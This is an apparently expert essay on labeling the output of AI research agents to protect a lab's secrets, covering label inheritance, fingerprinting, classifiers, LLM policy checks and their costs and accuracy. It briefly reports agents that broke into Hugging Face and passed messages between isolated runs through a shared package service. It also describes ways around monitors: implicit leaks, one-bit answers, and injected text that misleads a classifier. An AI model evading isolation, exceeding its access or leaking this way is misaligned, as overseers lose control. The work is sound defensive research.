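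If the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask an isolated second model with no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. If the agent opens that variable, its session takes on the variable's label. As a compromise, FIDES can restrict the answer to a narrow form, such as yes or no or a choice from a fixed list, and record that form in the label. A policy can then treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text.

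This compromise works better against the main threat FIDES addresses, malicious instructions hidden in a document, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. It can still reveal a finding. In the near-duplicate experiment, the answer to "Does filtering from halfway beat filtering from the start?" is the discovery itself, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one setting among a million. *SPA* (2026), a later design, has no such exception in its basic rule. The isolated model's output keeps the combined label of its inputs, joined with the label of whatever condition caused the step to run.

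*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) separates explicit flow, in which the output contains pieces of the source, perhaps reworded, from implicit flow, in which the source only affects the decision to produce the output. An agent that learns from a restricted report that the halfway point is best, then starts a public demonstration run at that point, has leaked the finding without quoting the report. FIDES guarantees only that explicit flows comply with the policy. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking implicit flows as well would rule out almost any outside action after the agent had read a secret.

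FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks in four simulated settings, with some of the tasks under attack. Label checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 against a basic agent to zero. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
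| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model. The models tested are now old, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes with variables. A larger limitation is that FIDES hid data in these tests only when it was untrustworthy, never because it was secret. The results show that labeled variables are workable, but they don't measure how much a research agent could do without seeing its company's secrets.

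I expect that how well this labeling works depends on how often an agent's next step depends on the data it has read. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of the workspace tasks and about 44% of the banking tasks this way. The share for research is closer to that of banking, or higher, because an agent has to read one result to choose the next experiment.

### Checking which inputs mattered

An agent may open 40 files and use only six. If it opened a restricted file but did not use it, giving the output that file's strict label protects nothing. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to drop such labels safely.

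The system first runs the model on all the documents. It then removes the documents with the strictest labels and measures how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from the rest. If the answer is almost as likely, the system discards it, runs the model again on the smaller set, and releases the new answer under the lower label. The method is safe because the model doesn't see the restricted documents in the run that produces the released answer. A poor estimate of which documents mattered can make that answer worse, but cannot add restricted information to it.

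Siddiqui and colleagues tried this with versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. In their hardest test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, and the method found exactly the right set of minimal labels 86% of the time. On questions about pairs of news articles, the usual rule was too strict in 647 cases, of which the smaller model corrected 57% and the larger one 39%. Of 40 made-up conversations with an assistant that used search tools, 20 had a needlessly strict label, and the method lowered at least 17 of those. The news and conversation tests used labels for trustworthiness rather than secrecy, but the mechanism is the same.

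The study also tested asking the model which documents it had relied on, which would take far less computation. In the 14-document test, the larger model named exactly the right documents about 13% of the time. Current models would surely do better, but a company that trusts the model's answer and releases the original text has no protection when the answer is wrong.

The method requires extra model calls. Two or three ranked levels need only a few, but 14 documents with separate labels have 16,384 possible combinations, and a company with many compartments gets closer to that case. Long runs are a harder problem. If the agent opened the restricted report early on, its later notes and code edits may all draw on it. They carry its label too, so they have to be removed along with the report, and the second run has to repeat much of the work. The method is therefore better suited to answering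 a question from a set of documents than to two days of experiments.

Other approaches are still at the research stage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using labels that record how much information an output holds about each input, and tracing influence inside the model.

### Lowering a label on purpose

The remaining remedy is declassification, in which an authorized person or system lowers a label after a check. People do this reliably but slowly. If a company has 1,000 runs a day and 55% of them end up Restricted, spending five minutes reviewing each takes 46 hours a day, or about six full-time reviewers. Letting users remove labels at will is quicker but defeats the purpose. A 2024 Microsoft page said users could always override or replace a label that Copilot's output had inherited.

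Several designs from 2026 automate part of the check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps a conservative list of every record the agent has accessed, and a separate checker compares the outgoing text with those records. Because the checker looks for specific secrets, it can catch a paraphrase that a general filter would miss. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a language model identify the passages relevant to a release, but the release depends on fixed conditions and the model's explanation cannot authorize it. *MNC* (2026) focuses on messages between agents. It declassifies only limited, structured information for the recipient and supplements access control and label tracking.

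These checks all bring back the need to judge content, which inheritance was meant to avoid, but for fewer texts and with the sources at hand. Who may approve a downgrade is a matter for the review process.

### Inputs that never had a label

Inheritance depends on the inputs having correct labels. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving any unlabeled document the strictest label. This is safe, but if 5% of a store is unlabeled, 87% of runs that read 40 files at random will produce output under the strictest label. Most companies that start labeling will have far more than 5% unlabeled. If they treat those files as Internal instead, agents can copy secrets from old reports into unprotected output.

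*Doc library default labeling for SharePoint Online and Copilot* (2025) describes Microsoft's option to set a default label for a whole SharePoint document library. The label applies to unprotected Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and Copilot's output can inherit it. The same approach would work for a code repository or a log directory. A default label for each project is much better than no label, but it is imprecise, since the dependency list gets the same label as the recipe.

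Some inputs are easy to forget because they are not files. Costa and colleagues label the user's instructions as public by default but allow other labels. That default is mostly reasonable in an office, but in the near-duplicate experiment the researcher's two-sentence request contains the whole idea, so the session should start at Restricted: HERON before the agent opens anything. Other inputs arrive by routes that the log does not cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had used a shared service for downloading software packages to pass messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated. A label tracker that watched only files and approved tools would have missed those messages.

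### Findings stricter than their sources

Even if every input is labeled correctly, an output can inherit too low a label when the agent discovers something new, which is the case that matters most to a research company. In the near-duplicate experiment, suppose the request was vaguer and the agent came up with the filtering trick itself. It read Internal training code and public documentation, ran some jobs, and found that starting halfway saves computing power. The join of Internal and Public is Internal, so the summary inherits Internal, but under the tests in the label scheme it should be Highly restricted.

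The tracking worked correctly. The lattice model keeps existing secrets from moving to places with looser labels, but this secret did not exist until the runs finished. The same problem arises when an agent combines facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together, as with the plotting script and the dependency list.

A company can patch this by labeling new information at its source. For example, it could label every metric from the pretraining cluster Restricted, so that any session that reads one inherits the label. The summary would then be labeled Restricted, which is still one level too low. The results of every failed test and routine check on that cluster would also become Restricted, which brings back label creep. The inherited label is best treated as a minimum, and the labeler has to examine the summary's content to tell whether it needs a stricter one.

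## Labeling an output by inspecting its content

Software can inspect an artifact's content in several ways, which differ greatly in speed. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, ran two of them on the same 1,000 documents. A set of fixed search patterns took 0.2 milliseconds per document, and a language model took 4.4 seconds, about 22,000 times as long. Research agents produce so much output that a labeler can use the slow method only on files that the fast ones leave undecided.

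### Searching for passwords and keys

Credentials such as passwords and access keys are the easiest secrets to find, because many have a fixed form. A regular expression is a search pattern that describes such a form, for instance a known prefix followed by sixteen letters and digits. Dobrovolskyi's open-source system, TorchSight, has 48 patterns for finding items such as the prefixes of Amazon cloud keys, private-key file headers, and digit strings that pass the checksum built into card numbers.

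Some keys have no prefix and are just random characters. Scanners such as TruffleHog and GitLeaks look for these by measuring a string's entropy, which is high when the string uses many different characters about equally often:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string that consists of character *i*. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0, "password" scores 2.75, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4. The scanner flags long strings that score above a set limit.

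These checks need almost no setup beyond adding the formats of the organization's own keys. They work well on code, because people and agents paste keys into scripts, and on logs, because a program that lists its settings at startup may print a key among them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists logs, caches and a model's answers as places where confidential content leaks. But research logs contain many harmless random strings that a scanner can mistake for keys, such as checksums, run identifiers and the 40-character codes that identify versions of a program. A company can tell the scanner to skip those formats, but it may then miss a real key that shares one of them.

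Patterns also ignore context. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) gives the example of "sk-proj-abc123def456", which may be a live key or a placeholder from a manual, depending on the surrounding text. A finding written in prose has no fixed form to match, and TorchSight's 48 patterns recognized none of the confidential documents in Dobrovolskyi's test. A match is therefore a good reason to raise a label and replace the exposed key, but the absence of a match is no reason to lower a label.

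### Looking for copies of known secrets

Exact matching compares an artifact with a list of things the company already knows to be secret. For whole files, the software computes a hash of each secret file, a short number that stands for its content, and looks for artifacts with the same hash. This finds a copy under any file name but misses a copy with even one changed character, because its hash is different.

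The software can also search for particular strings, including compartment codewords, which work best if they are rare. The codeword "heron" would produce many false matches in the output of an agent training an image model on bird photographs. METR's two-word codenames, such as "playful-panda", rarely turn up by accident. At its fourth security level, RAND suggests planting "canary" variants of sensitive material, such as slightly altered training recipes or settings, and watching for them outside authorized channels. An odd learning rate such as 0.000317 is easy to search for, and if each group has its own version, the value identifies the group whose copy leaked. However, if the variants are in a store that agents read, an agent may run an altered recipe and build on a slightly wrong result.

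Fingerprinting finds partial copies by hashing pieces of the text. Suppose the company has registered the sentence "Start the duplicate filter halfway through training." The software converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation, and takes every overlapping run of three words. It then hashes each run and stores the hashes.

Real systems use hash functions that are practically impossible to reverse, but a toy version shows the steps. Each word's value is the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet, so "the" is 20 + 8 + 5 = 33. The value of each run of three words is 100 times the first word's value, plus 10 times the second's, plus the third's, so "Start the duplicate" is 7,800 + 330 + 91 = 8,221. The table compares the original with a copy that replaces "halfway" with "midway", and with a rewording, "Remove repeated documents from the midpoint on."

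| Original | Copy with one word changed | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| start the duplicate: 8221 | start the duplicate: **8221** | remove repeated documents: 8654 |
| the duplicate filter: 4280 | the duplicate filter: **4280** | repeated documents from: 8592 |
| duplicate filter halfway: 9876 | duplicate filter midway: 9875 | documents from the: 11953 |
| filter halfway through: 7857 | filter midway through: 7847 | from the midpoint: 5630 |
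| halfway through training: 8662 | midway through training: 8562 | the midpoint on: 4329 |

The edited copy still shares two of the five fingerprints, and a longer message that quoted the whole sentence would share all five. The rewording shares none, although it reveals the same finding.

If each run has n words, one changed word can break up to n runs, so short runs survive editing better. But short runs also match ordinary phrases such as "the learning rate". The company can reduce those matches by deleting any fingerprint that also occurs in public documentation or in its own Internal files.

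Short runs are also easier to guess. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are a trillion possible three-word runs, and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in about 17 minutes. Someone who stole the fingerprints could then chain the overlapping runs back into sentences. The fingerprint store therefore needs a strict label, unless the software mixes a secret key into every hash.

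Fingerprinting works only after someone has identified the sensitive text, but the software can register text automatically whenever a file receives a strict label. The fingerprints need little storage. Ten thousand reports of 1,000 words each produce about ten million fingerprints, which take up 80 megabytes at eight bytes each.

Matching hashed three-word runs against restricted documents works best on tool-call logs and transcripts, because these contain passages that the agent's tools copied word for word. A log with 360 consecutive words from a restricted report contains 358 matching runs. The software has to strip out the line numbers that many tools print beside a file's text, because they interrupt the runs. In code, renaming a few variables breaks most matches. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder before hashing restores the matches, but it also makes one textbook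 training loop look much like another.

### Why an ordinary summary escapes

Fingerprints can miss sensitive output even when an agent isn't trying to disguise it. When an agent summarizes an experiment, it writes new sentences, omits most of the source and calculates figures that don't appear in it. For example, if one log records 1,000 chip-hours without a filter and another records 800 with it, the agent may write that the filter "saves a fifth". Neither log contains that phrase, and if the finding is new, the fingerprint store doesn't contain it either. A one-page summary is therefore among the files that fingerprints are least likely to catch.

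According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of semantic privacy in language models, abstracted summaries can reveal private content that measures based on counting shared words miss. The survey names alternatives that compare meaning. One way to compare meaning is with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rewording in the table would probably have an embedding close to the original's. But a published paper that recommends removing duplicates before training starts might also have a close embedding, because the topic is the same and only the timing differs.

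In an entailment check, a model judges whether one text implies another. This suits a classification guide because each entry is a statement. For example, the labeler can check whether a summary implies that starting the filter partway through works better than starting it at the beginning. Comparing 100,000 artifacts a day against 1,000 guide entries would take 100 million checks, so the labeler would first use embeddings to select the few entries most similar to each artifact.

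*SemTrace* (2026) describes a signature carried by a document's meaning. The method assigns each protected document a code and looks for traces of that code in text that a language model wrote after exposure to the document. In preliminary tests on peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences, it still detected 68% and 92% of the protected reviews after neutral paraphrasing. Such a signature could help trace a known report after an agent rewords it, but it can't help with a finding that no document has yet described.

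### Classifiers trained on labeled files

A classifier learns to tell sensitive text from harmless text using examples that people have already labeled. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared six such classifiers in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, using 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, about half of which carried restricted markings.

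Three of the six classifiers rely on word counts. In the simplest version of the method, known as TF-IDF, a word's weight in a document is

weight = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(*N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 files, "the" occurs in all of them and has a weight of zero. If "deduplication" occurs in 100 files, three uses in one file give it a weight of 6 with base-10 logarithms. The classifier learns how strongly each word points toward a sensitive label, then adds up the evidence. This runs on an ordinary processor, and tuning one such classifier took Zainab and colleagues about six minutes. But it ignores word order, so "halfway beats the start" and "the start beats halfway" get the same score.

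The other three classifiers were small language models, including BERT, that take account of the words on either side of each word. Zainab and colleagues trained them further on the cables. The models separated sensitive from harmless cables somewhat better than word counts did, though not in every case.

Either kind of classifier needs many labeled examples. If 1% of a company's artifacts are sensitive, people would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen files to find 1,000 sensitive ones. They can save time by starting with files that match the classification guide and then labeling the ones that would improve the classifier most. Dobrovolskyi had the language model GPT-4 write about half of his training examples. He also included "hard negatives", documents close to the boundary, such as safe files that look dangerous. A research company could pair a textbook training loop with its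 private variation, or a failed run that produced a result with one that crashed at startup. Having an outside model write those pairs would require sending it the secrets.

Classification markings have to be removed from the training text. The original cables contained phrases such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and a classifier trained on them learns to recognize those phrases. One classifier scored 99% with the markings in place and about 86% after Zainab and colleagues removed them. A classifier trained on files that contain the word HERON would likewise learn to recognize that word.

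A classifier trained on the pretraining team's reports may also do badly on another team's. Larooij and Graus (2026) point out in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* that the results of earlier classifiers for government records varied with whose documents they were trained on. Zainab and colleagues note that any change of policy requires fully retraining the classifier, whereas a guide entry can expire on the day the company publishes a method.

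Word-based classifiers tend to learn which project a text comes from and are worse at telling whether it contains a discovery, because a harmless report about the duplicate-finding software uses much the same vocabulary as the report of the finding. They are therefore useful for picking out reports that deserve a closer look. They are weaker on logs, which are mostly numbers, and on code unless they were trained on it. Microsoft's Purview includes both trainable classifiers and pattern-based detectors, and Microsoft applies them to the prompts and responses of AI apps.

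The classifier may reveal sensitive information, since its word weights amount to a list of sensitive terms. RAND advises companies to restrict any model trained on insights to the security boundary that the insights came from, and that advice should also apply to the classifier.

### Giving a language model the written policy

A language model can apply a policy it was not trained on. In PolicyGuard, Park and colleagues give the model the whole policy as a 106-line plain text file, along with each text to be judged. The file defines eight categories, including credentials, customer secrets and proprietary code. It states the conditions for allowing, blocking or reviewing a text and gives 12 worked examples. The model returns its decision and the categories that apply.

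Changing the policy means editing the file. Park and colleagues refined theirs in about 15 minutes by adding ten lines. One addition requires the model to judge texts described as "for testing purposes" by their content. The same policy worked much less well with one of the four models they tried, so a company can't assume that a file that works with one model will work with its successor. They tested the system on prompts for coding agents, but the output of research agents is longer and harder to judge.

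PolicyGuard's answer doesn't include the reason that the label scheme calls for. Larooij and Graus had a model write down its reasoning when they tested whether software could find sentences that reveal a government's internal deliberations. Their prompt set out the legal criteria. Before giving its verdict, the model had to write whether the sentence concerned an undecided matter and whether it expressed an opinion or recommendation. They also tried adding examples that the model had previously got wrong. With both the written reasoning and the examples, the small model they ran on their own hardware found more of the protected sentences than it did with a bare question.

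The tests in the label scheme can serve as the same kind of checklist. The answers for the summary of the near-duplicate experiment might look like this.

| Question | Labeler's answer |
|---|---|
| Does it match an entry in the guide? | No |
| Does it report a new result or setting? | Yes, the filter's starting point and the computing power it saves |
| Has anyone published this in the same detail? | No match in the local copy of the literature |
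| Could an outsider reproduce the gain? | Yes, the summary includes the method, the timing and the type of model |
| Which passage decided it? | "Start the filter at 50% of training steps" |
| Label | Highly restricted: HERON |

Larooij and Graus warn that a model's explanations are plausible but not necessarily correct. Ordinary software can at least check parts of them, such as whether the quoted passage occurs in the file and whether any guide entry the model mentions exists. A false quotation is a good reason to run the model's check again.

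Of the methods described so far, this one is best suited to reports, because it can match a reworded statement to the rule that covers it. It can also identify "dedup_start: 0.5" as the sensitive line in a forty-line settings file, provided the guide mentions that setting. Code is harder, because the model has to compare it with current literature and the company's own register to know whether a dozen lines differ from common practice. The model may learn nothing from a log of unnamed numbers. It also cannot recognize a finding that is spread over two files when it receives only one of them.

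The text under inspection can also mislead the model. Agents' transcripts are full of instructions, and a comment such as "approved for public release" may influence the classification even if nobody intended it to. PolicyGuard's policy includes an instruction to treat everything the model receives as material to classify, but Park and colleagues still consider manipulation of the classifier an open concern. The inherited label gives some protection if ordinary software enforces it as a minimum, because a misled model could then fail to raise the label but could not lower it.

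A model sometimes returns no usable answer. PolicyGuard blocks the text if the model takes more than ten seconds or returns an unrecognized decision. About 10% of the responses in its main test were not in the required format, so the software had to extract the decision another way. A labeler that works through stored files can try again and keep the file under a strict provisional label until it has an answer.

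### Reading a long log to the end

Some published systems inspect only the beginning of a document. TorchSight cuts text files off at 6,000 characters, and the BERT-type models that Zainab and colleagues tested stop at 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The median sensitive cable in their data had 276 words, so the models missed the end of at least half of the sensitive cables.

A training log can be far longer. One with 12,000 lines of 100 characters has 1.2 million characters, or 200 times TorchSight's limit. The first 6,000 characters would include the settings printed at startup but not the final score or anything the agent wrote in between. The labeler has to process the log in overlapping pieces, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one piece appears whole in the next. With an overlap of 500 characters, the log takes 219 pieces instead of 200.

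Splitting multiplies the false alarms. Suppose the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and the labeler restricts a log whenever it flags any piece. For a harmless log of 200 pieces, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So about 87% of harmless logs of that length would be restricted. To reduce that to 1%, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 20,000.

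This calculation treats the errors as independent. Pieces of the same log resemble each other, so in practice the false flags would cluster, with dozens in some logs and none in others. The share of restricted logs would therefore be below 87%, but probably still far too high.

The labeler can combine the results for the pieces in other ways. The table shows how they affect harmless logs of 200 pieces, again assuming that errors are independent.

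| Rule for restricting a log | Harmless logs restricted |
|---|---|
| At least one piece flagged | 87% |
| At least three pieces flagged | 32% |
| At least six pieces flagged | 1.6% |
| At least one piece flagged by two separate checks, each wrong on 1% of harmless pieces | 2% |

Counting flags works if sensitive material fills much of the log, but it is dangerous if the sensitive finding takes up only one line. With a threshold of six flags, a log with a single sensitive piece would be restricted only if at least five harmless pieces were also falsely flagged, which happens about one time in twenty.

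A second check on the flagged pieces is usually better, because it can examine each one along with the surrounding text. However, it also wrongly clears some sensitive pieces. If each check catches 90% of sensitive pieces and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 81%. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second one removes few false alarms.

Some classifiers give each piece a probability of being sensitive. Using these to compute the chance that at least one piece is sensitive repeats the problem, because two hundred pieces with a probability of 1% each yield the same 87%.

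Shortening the log first is often the most useful step. Most lines in a training log differ only in their numbers, so software can replace the numbers with a placeholder, group the lines that then match, and keep the first and last of each group. The 12,000 lines may shrink to a few hundred, which fit into three or four pieces. This also puts the settings from the top of the log next to the final score, and the two together may reveal a finding that neither reveals alone. Fast checks for credentials and copied passages should still run on the full log, because the shortened one may omit a line they would flag.

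### Running the model locally or in the cloud

A cloud service can label a secret document only if the company sends it the document. Dobrovolskyi points out that this creates the exposure DLP is supposed to prevent, and that documents pass through someone else's systems even when the provider offers contractual guarantees. The company can't send only the harmless files, because it needs the service to identify them. A system like PolicyGuard, whose models Park and colleagues ran on Amazon's cloud, also sends the written policy with every text, and that policy is itself a sensitive document.

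RAND includes vendors whose security tools can access a company's code among those an attacker could exploit. At RAND's fourth security level, developers who work with sensitive insights don't use AI coding assistants that communicate with outside companies. An outside labeling service would receive much of the same material, so it would be hard to justify at that level.

Local models are now a practical alternative to cloud models. TorchSight uses a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 that Dobrovolskyi trained for the task and compressed to about 17 gigabytes. The scanner runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory and contacts no outside server. Larooij and Graus ran a nine-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In their tests, carefully written prompts brought its performance close to that of a commercial cloud model.

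A company that runs a local model has to maintain it. Dobrovolskyi found that when he sent text to his local model through the wrong interface, the model continued the text instead of classifying it, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A company could miss such a failure if the model labeled every file harmless, so each batch should include a few files whose labels are already known.

An AI company may be able to use one of its own large models as the labeler. The harder problem is that a single labeler sees every compartment's secrets. Running a separate copy for each compartment, without tools or internet access, limits what an attacker could learn from any one copy. The labeler's records also need protection, because the passages it quotes as reasons are a collection of the company's most sensitive sentences. Each quoted passage should have the same label as the file it came from.

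### What the computing costs

At 4.4 seconds each, 100,000 artifacts a day take about 122 machine-hours to process, which would keep about five machines running around the clock. TorchSight's patterns would process the same files in 20 seconds.

The 4.4-second figure applies to documents of up to 6,000 characters, and longer logs increase the total. If 5,000 of the 100,000 artifacts are logs that each split into 200 pieces, the model processes almost 1.1 million pieces. That takes about 1,340 machine-hours a day, or 56 machines. Shortening each log to three pieces first cuts the total to about 134 machine-hours.

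The length of the model's answer also affects labeling time. The same Qwen model without Dobrovolskyi's extra training took about 40 seconds per document, probably because it wrote longer answers. A labeler that has to give reasons will also take longer than one that returns a single word. To save time, it could answer the full checklist only for files it would restrict.

The language model quickly becomes impractical as a first check when the units of output are smaller. Anthropic's monitor makes about 32 million decisions a day. Labeling that many log entries a day at 4.4 seconds each would take more than 1,600 machines, while pattern matching would take one machine less than two hours.

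### The order of the checks

The methods that need the least compute should run first, but each result should be used only for what it can show. A pattern search can raise a label but not lower it. A fingerprint match identifies a known secret but doesn't show that the rest of the file is harmless. The order below takes these limits into account.

| Step | Applied to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | Every artifact | Sets the minimum |
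| Patterns, entropy checks, codewords and exact matches | The full text of every artifact | Can raise the label, and mask credentials |
| Fingerprints | The full text of every artifact | Copy the label of the matching source, if it is stricter |
| Trained classifier | Shortened logs and all other text | Excuses clearly harmless pieces from the next step |
| Language model with the written policy | What remains | Proposes a label, with the passage that led to it |
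| Person | Unknown answers and conflicts | Decides |

If the classifier lets 85% of 100,000 one-piece artifacts skip the language model, the model has to process the other 15,000, which takes about 18 machine-hours. Files that have inherited the highest level can usually skip the language model too, because it could not raise their level, although it might still find material from another compartment.

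The language model never checks the files that the classifier clears, so it can't catch any sensitive ones among them. If the classifier forwards 95% of sensitive files and the model catches 90% of those, the labeler catches 85.5%. The classifier should therefore clear only files that it scores as very unlikely to be sensitive. At its ordinary setting, BERT missed about 13% of the sensitive cables, which would be too many for this first step.

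### When inheritance and content disagree

The simplest rule is to join the two labels, as with the labels of several inputs:

ℓ(artifact) = ℓ(inherited) ⊔ ℓ(content).

This raises the label of a new finding whose inherited label was too low, such as the summary of the near-duplicate experiment. The disagreement may also mark a new discovery, so the labeler should alert the person who can add the finding to the guide. Later files can then match that entry.

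The opposite case is more common in a store with label creep. For example, a plotting script inherits the label Highly restricted because the agent opened a restricted report, but the content check finds nothing sensitive in the script. The labeler should keep the strict label, because failing to recognize a secret is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially in code. Content inspection also misses some leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a category of failures in which an agent exposes information that is not sensitive in isolation to the wrong audience. The inherited label gives a clue to the right audience that the text may lack.

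The content check is still useful because it can move the script up the list of files that someone might downgrade. A company can also approve narrow exceptions in advance. For instance, a fixed program could list the public software packages directly from the installed environment, without any text from the agent. That list could stay Internal unless one of the packages reveals the method.

Sometimes the labels point to different compartments. Suppose a file inherits Restricted: OTTER, but its text matches a fingerprint from HERON. The joined label protects the file by covering both compartments, but the log has no record of the agent reading anything from HERON. A long match with a report almost certainly means that the text arrived by a route the tracker doesn't cover, such as the shared package service in the Hugging Face attack. A match in meaning alone could also mean that the agent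 discovered the same thing independently. Someone needs to find out whether there was an unrecorded route, because every other file that passed through it would have too low a label.

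## How accurate automatic sensitivity judgments are

Researchers have tested sensitivity classifiers on diplomatic cables, White House papers, company emails, made-up business documents and web code. Accuracy in these tests ranges from about 50% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design. None of the test data contains machine-learning findings, so the results are only indirect evidence about a labeler for research agents.

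### Diplomatic cables

Zainab and colleagues tested six classifiers on 16,000 real government cables, each of which a US official had given one of seven markings when it was written. They treated Unclassified and For Official Use Only as harmless, and everything from Limited Official Use to Secret as sensitive, which made 52% of the cables sensitive. The boundary falls between two markings with similar names, so some cables on either side of it probably differ very little. They trained each classifier on four fifths of the cables and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every cable was used once for testing.

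The accuracy of logistic regression, a word-count classifier, fell from 99.0% on the raw collection of cables to 86.3% on a cleaned sample with officials' classification marks removed from the text. That means about 14 times as many errors. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of cables in the sample, but the effect of the marks still makes older results hard to use. For example, Zainab and colleagues mention a 2019 neural network that scored well on the same collection, but its creators did not describe removing the marks.

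| Classifier | Type | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Small language model | 89.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| ELECTRA | Small language model | 88.6% | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Support vector machine | Word counts | 86.4% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
| Logistic regression | Word counts | 86.3% | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| RoBERTa | Small language model | 85.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Naive Bayes | Word counts | 83.9% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

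The better classifiers in the table raise fewer false alarms than the worst one but miss about as many sensitive cables. At the rates shown, BERT missed about 1,120 of the 8,387 sensitive cables and wrongly flagged about 610 (8%) of the 7,613 harmless ones.

Length may have helped the classifiers. The median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median harmless one has 64, so any cutoff between those two numbers would sort at least half of each class correctly. The researchers report that a classifier using only length did much worse than all six models, but they don't give its score. The models may still have used length along with other cues, since BERT can easily tell a 64-word cable from one that fills its 256-token window. A research agent's logs are long whether or not they contain a finding, so length wouldn't help a classifier label them.

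The paper's text and tables also report different results for BERT. The main table gives BERT an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.3%, 0.43 points ahead of ELECTRA and 4.41 ahead of naive Bayes, but the text gives those leads as 2.39 and 6.37 points. The confidence intervals for BERT's leads over the other classifiers are all consistent with a BERT score of about 91.3%, so the statistical tests probably used a different training run than the table did. The paper also describes its F1 scores as averages over both classes, but they match the score for the sensitive class alone.

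The lower BERT figure is safer to use because a later paper from the same group supports it. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares BERT with a new system cable by cable, and the counts put BERT's accuracy near 89%. The new system combines BERT and RoBERTa on the first 256 tokens of a cable and also reads the last 256. It reached 90.7% accuracy, 92.0% recall and 90.5% precision on the same cables. Most of the improvement came from combining the two models on the first 256 tokens. Reading four sections of each cable worked worse than reading two.

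A much simpler change, penalizing plain BERT during training 1.6 times as heavily for missing a sensitive cable as for a false alarm, achieved two thirds of the gain in recall. It raised recall from 86.7% to 90.3% and lowered precision by about three points.

Adding a small language model to settle some disagreements between the new system and a separate word-based check raised the reported recall to 93.5%. This 1.5-point gain is hard to verify. It would mean about 128 more sensitive cables caught, but in the paper's direct comparison the two versions disagreed on only 96 cables. That comparison used a separate run, which may explain some of the difference.

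The system's confidence scores are a bigger problem for labeling. It misjudged 1,484 cables, often with confidence between 0.90 and 0.98, the same range as for many correct answers. A company that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss many of the errors.

### TorchSight

Dobrovolskyi tested TorchSight, a language model he trained to run locally, on 1,000 synthetic documents. 250 were harmless, and the rest contained credentials, personal data, financial records, medical records, confidential material or malicious content. Each system had to choose the right category for each document. The last column shows how often each system put a harmless document in another category.

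| System | Correct category | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 95.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, the same model before his training | 86.3% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% |
| 48 search patterns | 52.7% | 12.8% |

The commercial models recognized credentials more accurately than TorchSight, getting 99% to 100% right compared with its 96%. Their weakness was that they flagged harmless documents, which would make them tiresome to use every day. TorchSight's errors were less serious than its overall score suggests. It put 32 of the 100 medical documents in the wrong category, but that category was always a sensitive one. Its reported precision implies that it labeled only about seven of the 750 sensitive documents as harmless.

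TorchSight's lead would probably be smaller elsewhere. Dobrovolskyi created the system, its training data and the 1,000 test documents. He checked for exact duplicates but acknowledges that the synthetic training and test documents may still resemble each other. TorchSight was also trained on thousands of examples that used the test's instructions, while the commercial models were given the instructions without any examples. The untrained Qwen model had no such advantage and still beat all four commercial models, although it is small enough to run on a desktop computer. This suggests that the instructions or the test suited the commercial models badly. All four date from 2025, and their successors would probably do better.

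The category closest to research secrets is "confidential", where TorchSight and GPT-5 were right every time and Claude Opus 4 was right 61% of the time. Dobrovolskyi uses this category for military orders, intelligence and internal documents, and lists "TOP SECRET" markings as typical content. He doesn't describe removing these markings from the test documents, so they could explain some of the perfect scores, as with the 99.0% on the raw cables.

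He also tested the systems on 500 real or public documents. TorchSight scored 93.8%, compared with 86.6% for the untrained Qwen model, 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 82.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.8% for GPT-5. The test set has no separate categories for credentials, financial records or confidential material. Five of its six sources also supplied TorchSight's training data, though with different documents. The sixth was a set of medical transcriptions, on which TorchSight scored 82% and the four other models scored 100%. TorchSight labeled the remaining transcriptions as personal data, so it still recognized them as sensitive, but the result shows that its lead depends partly on familiar material.

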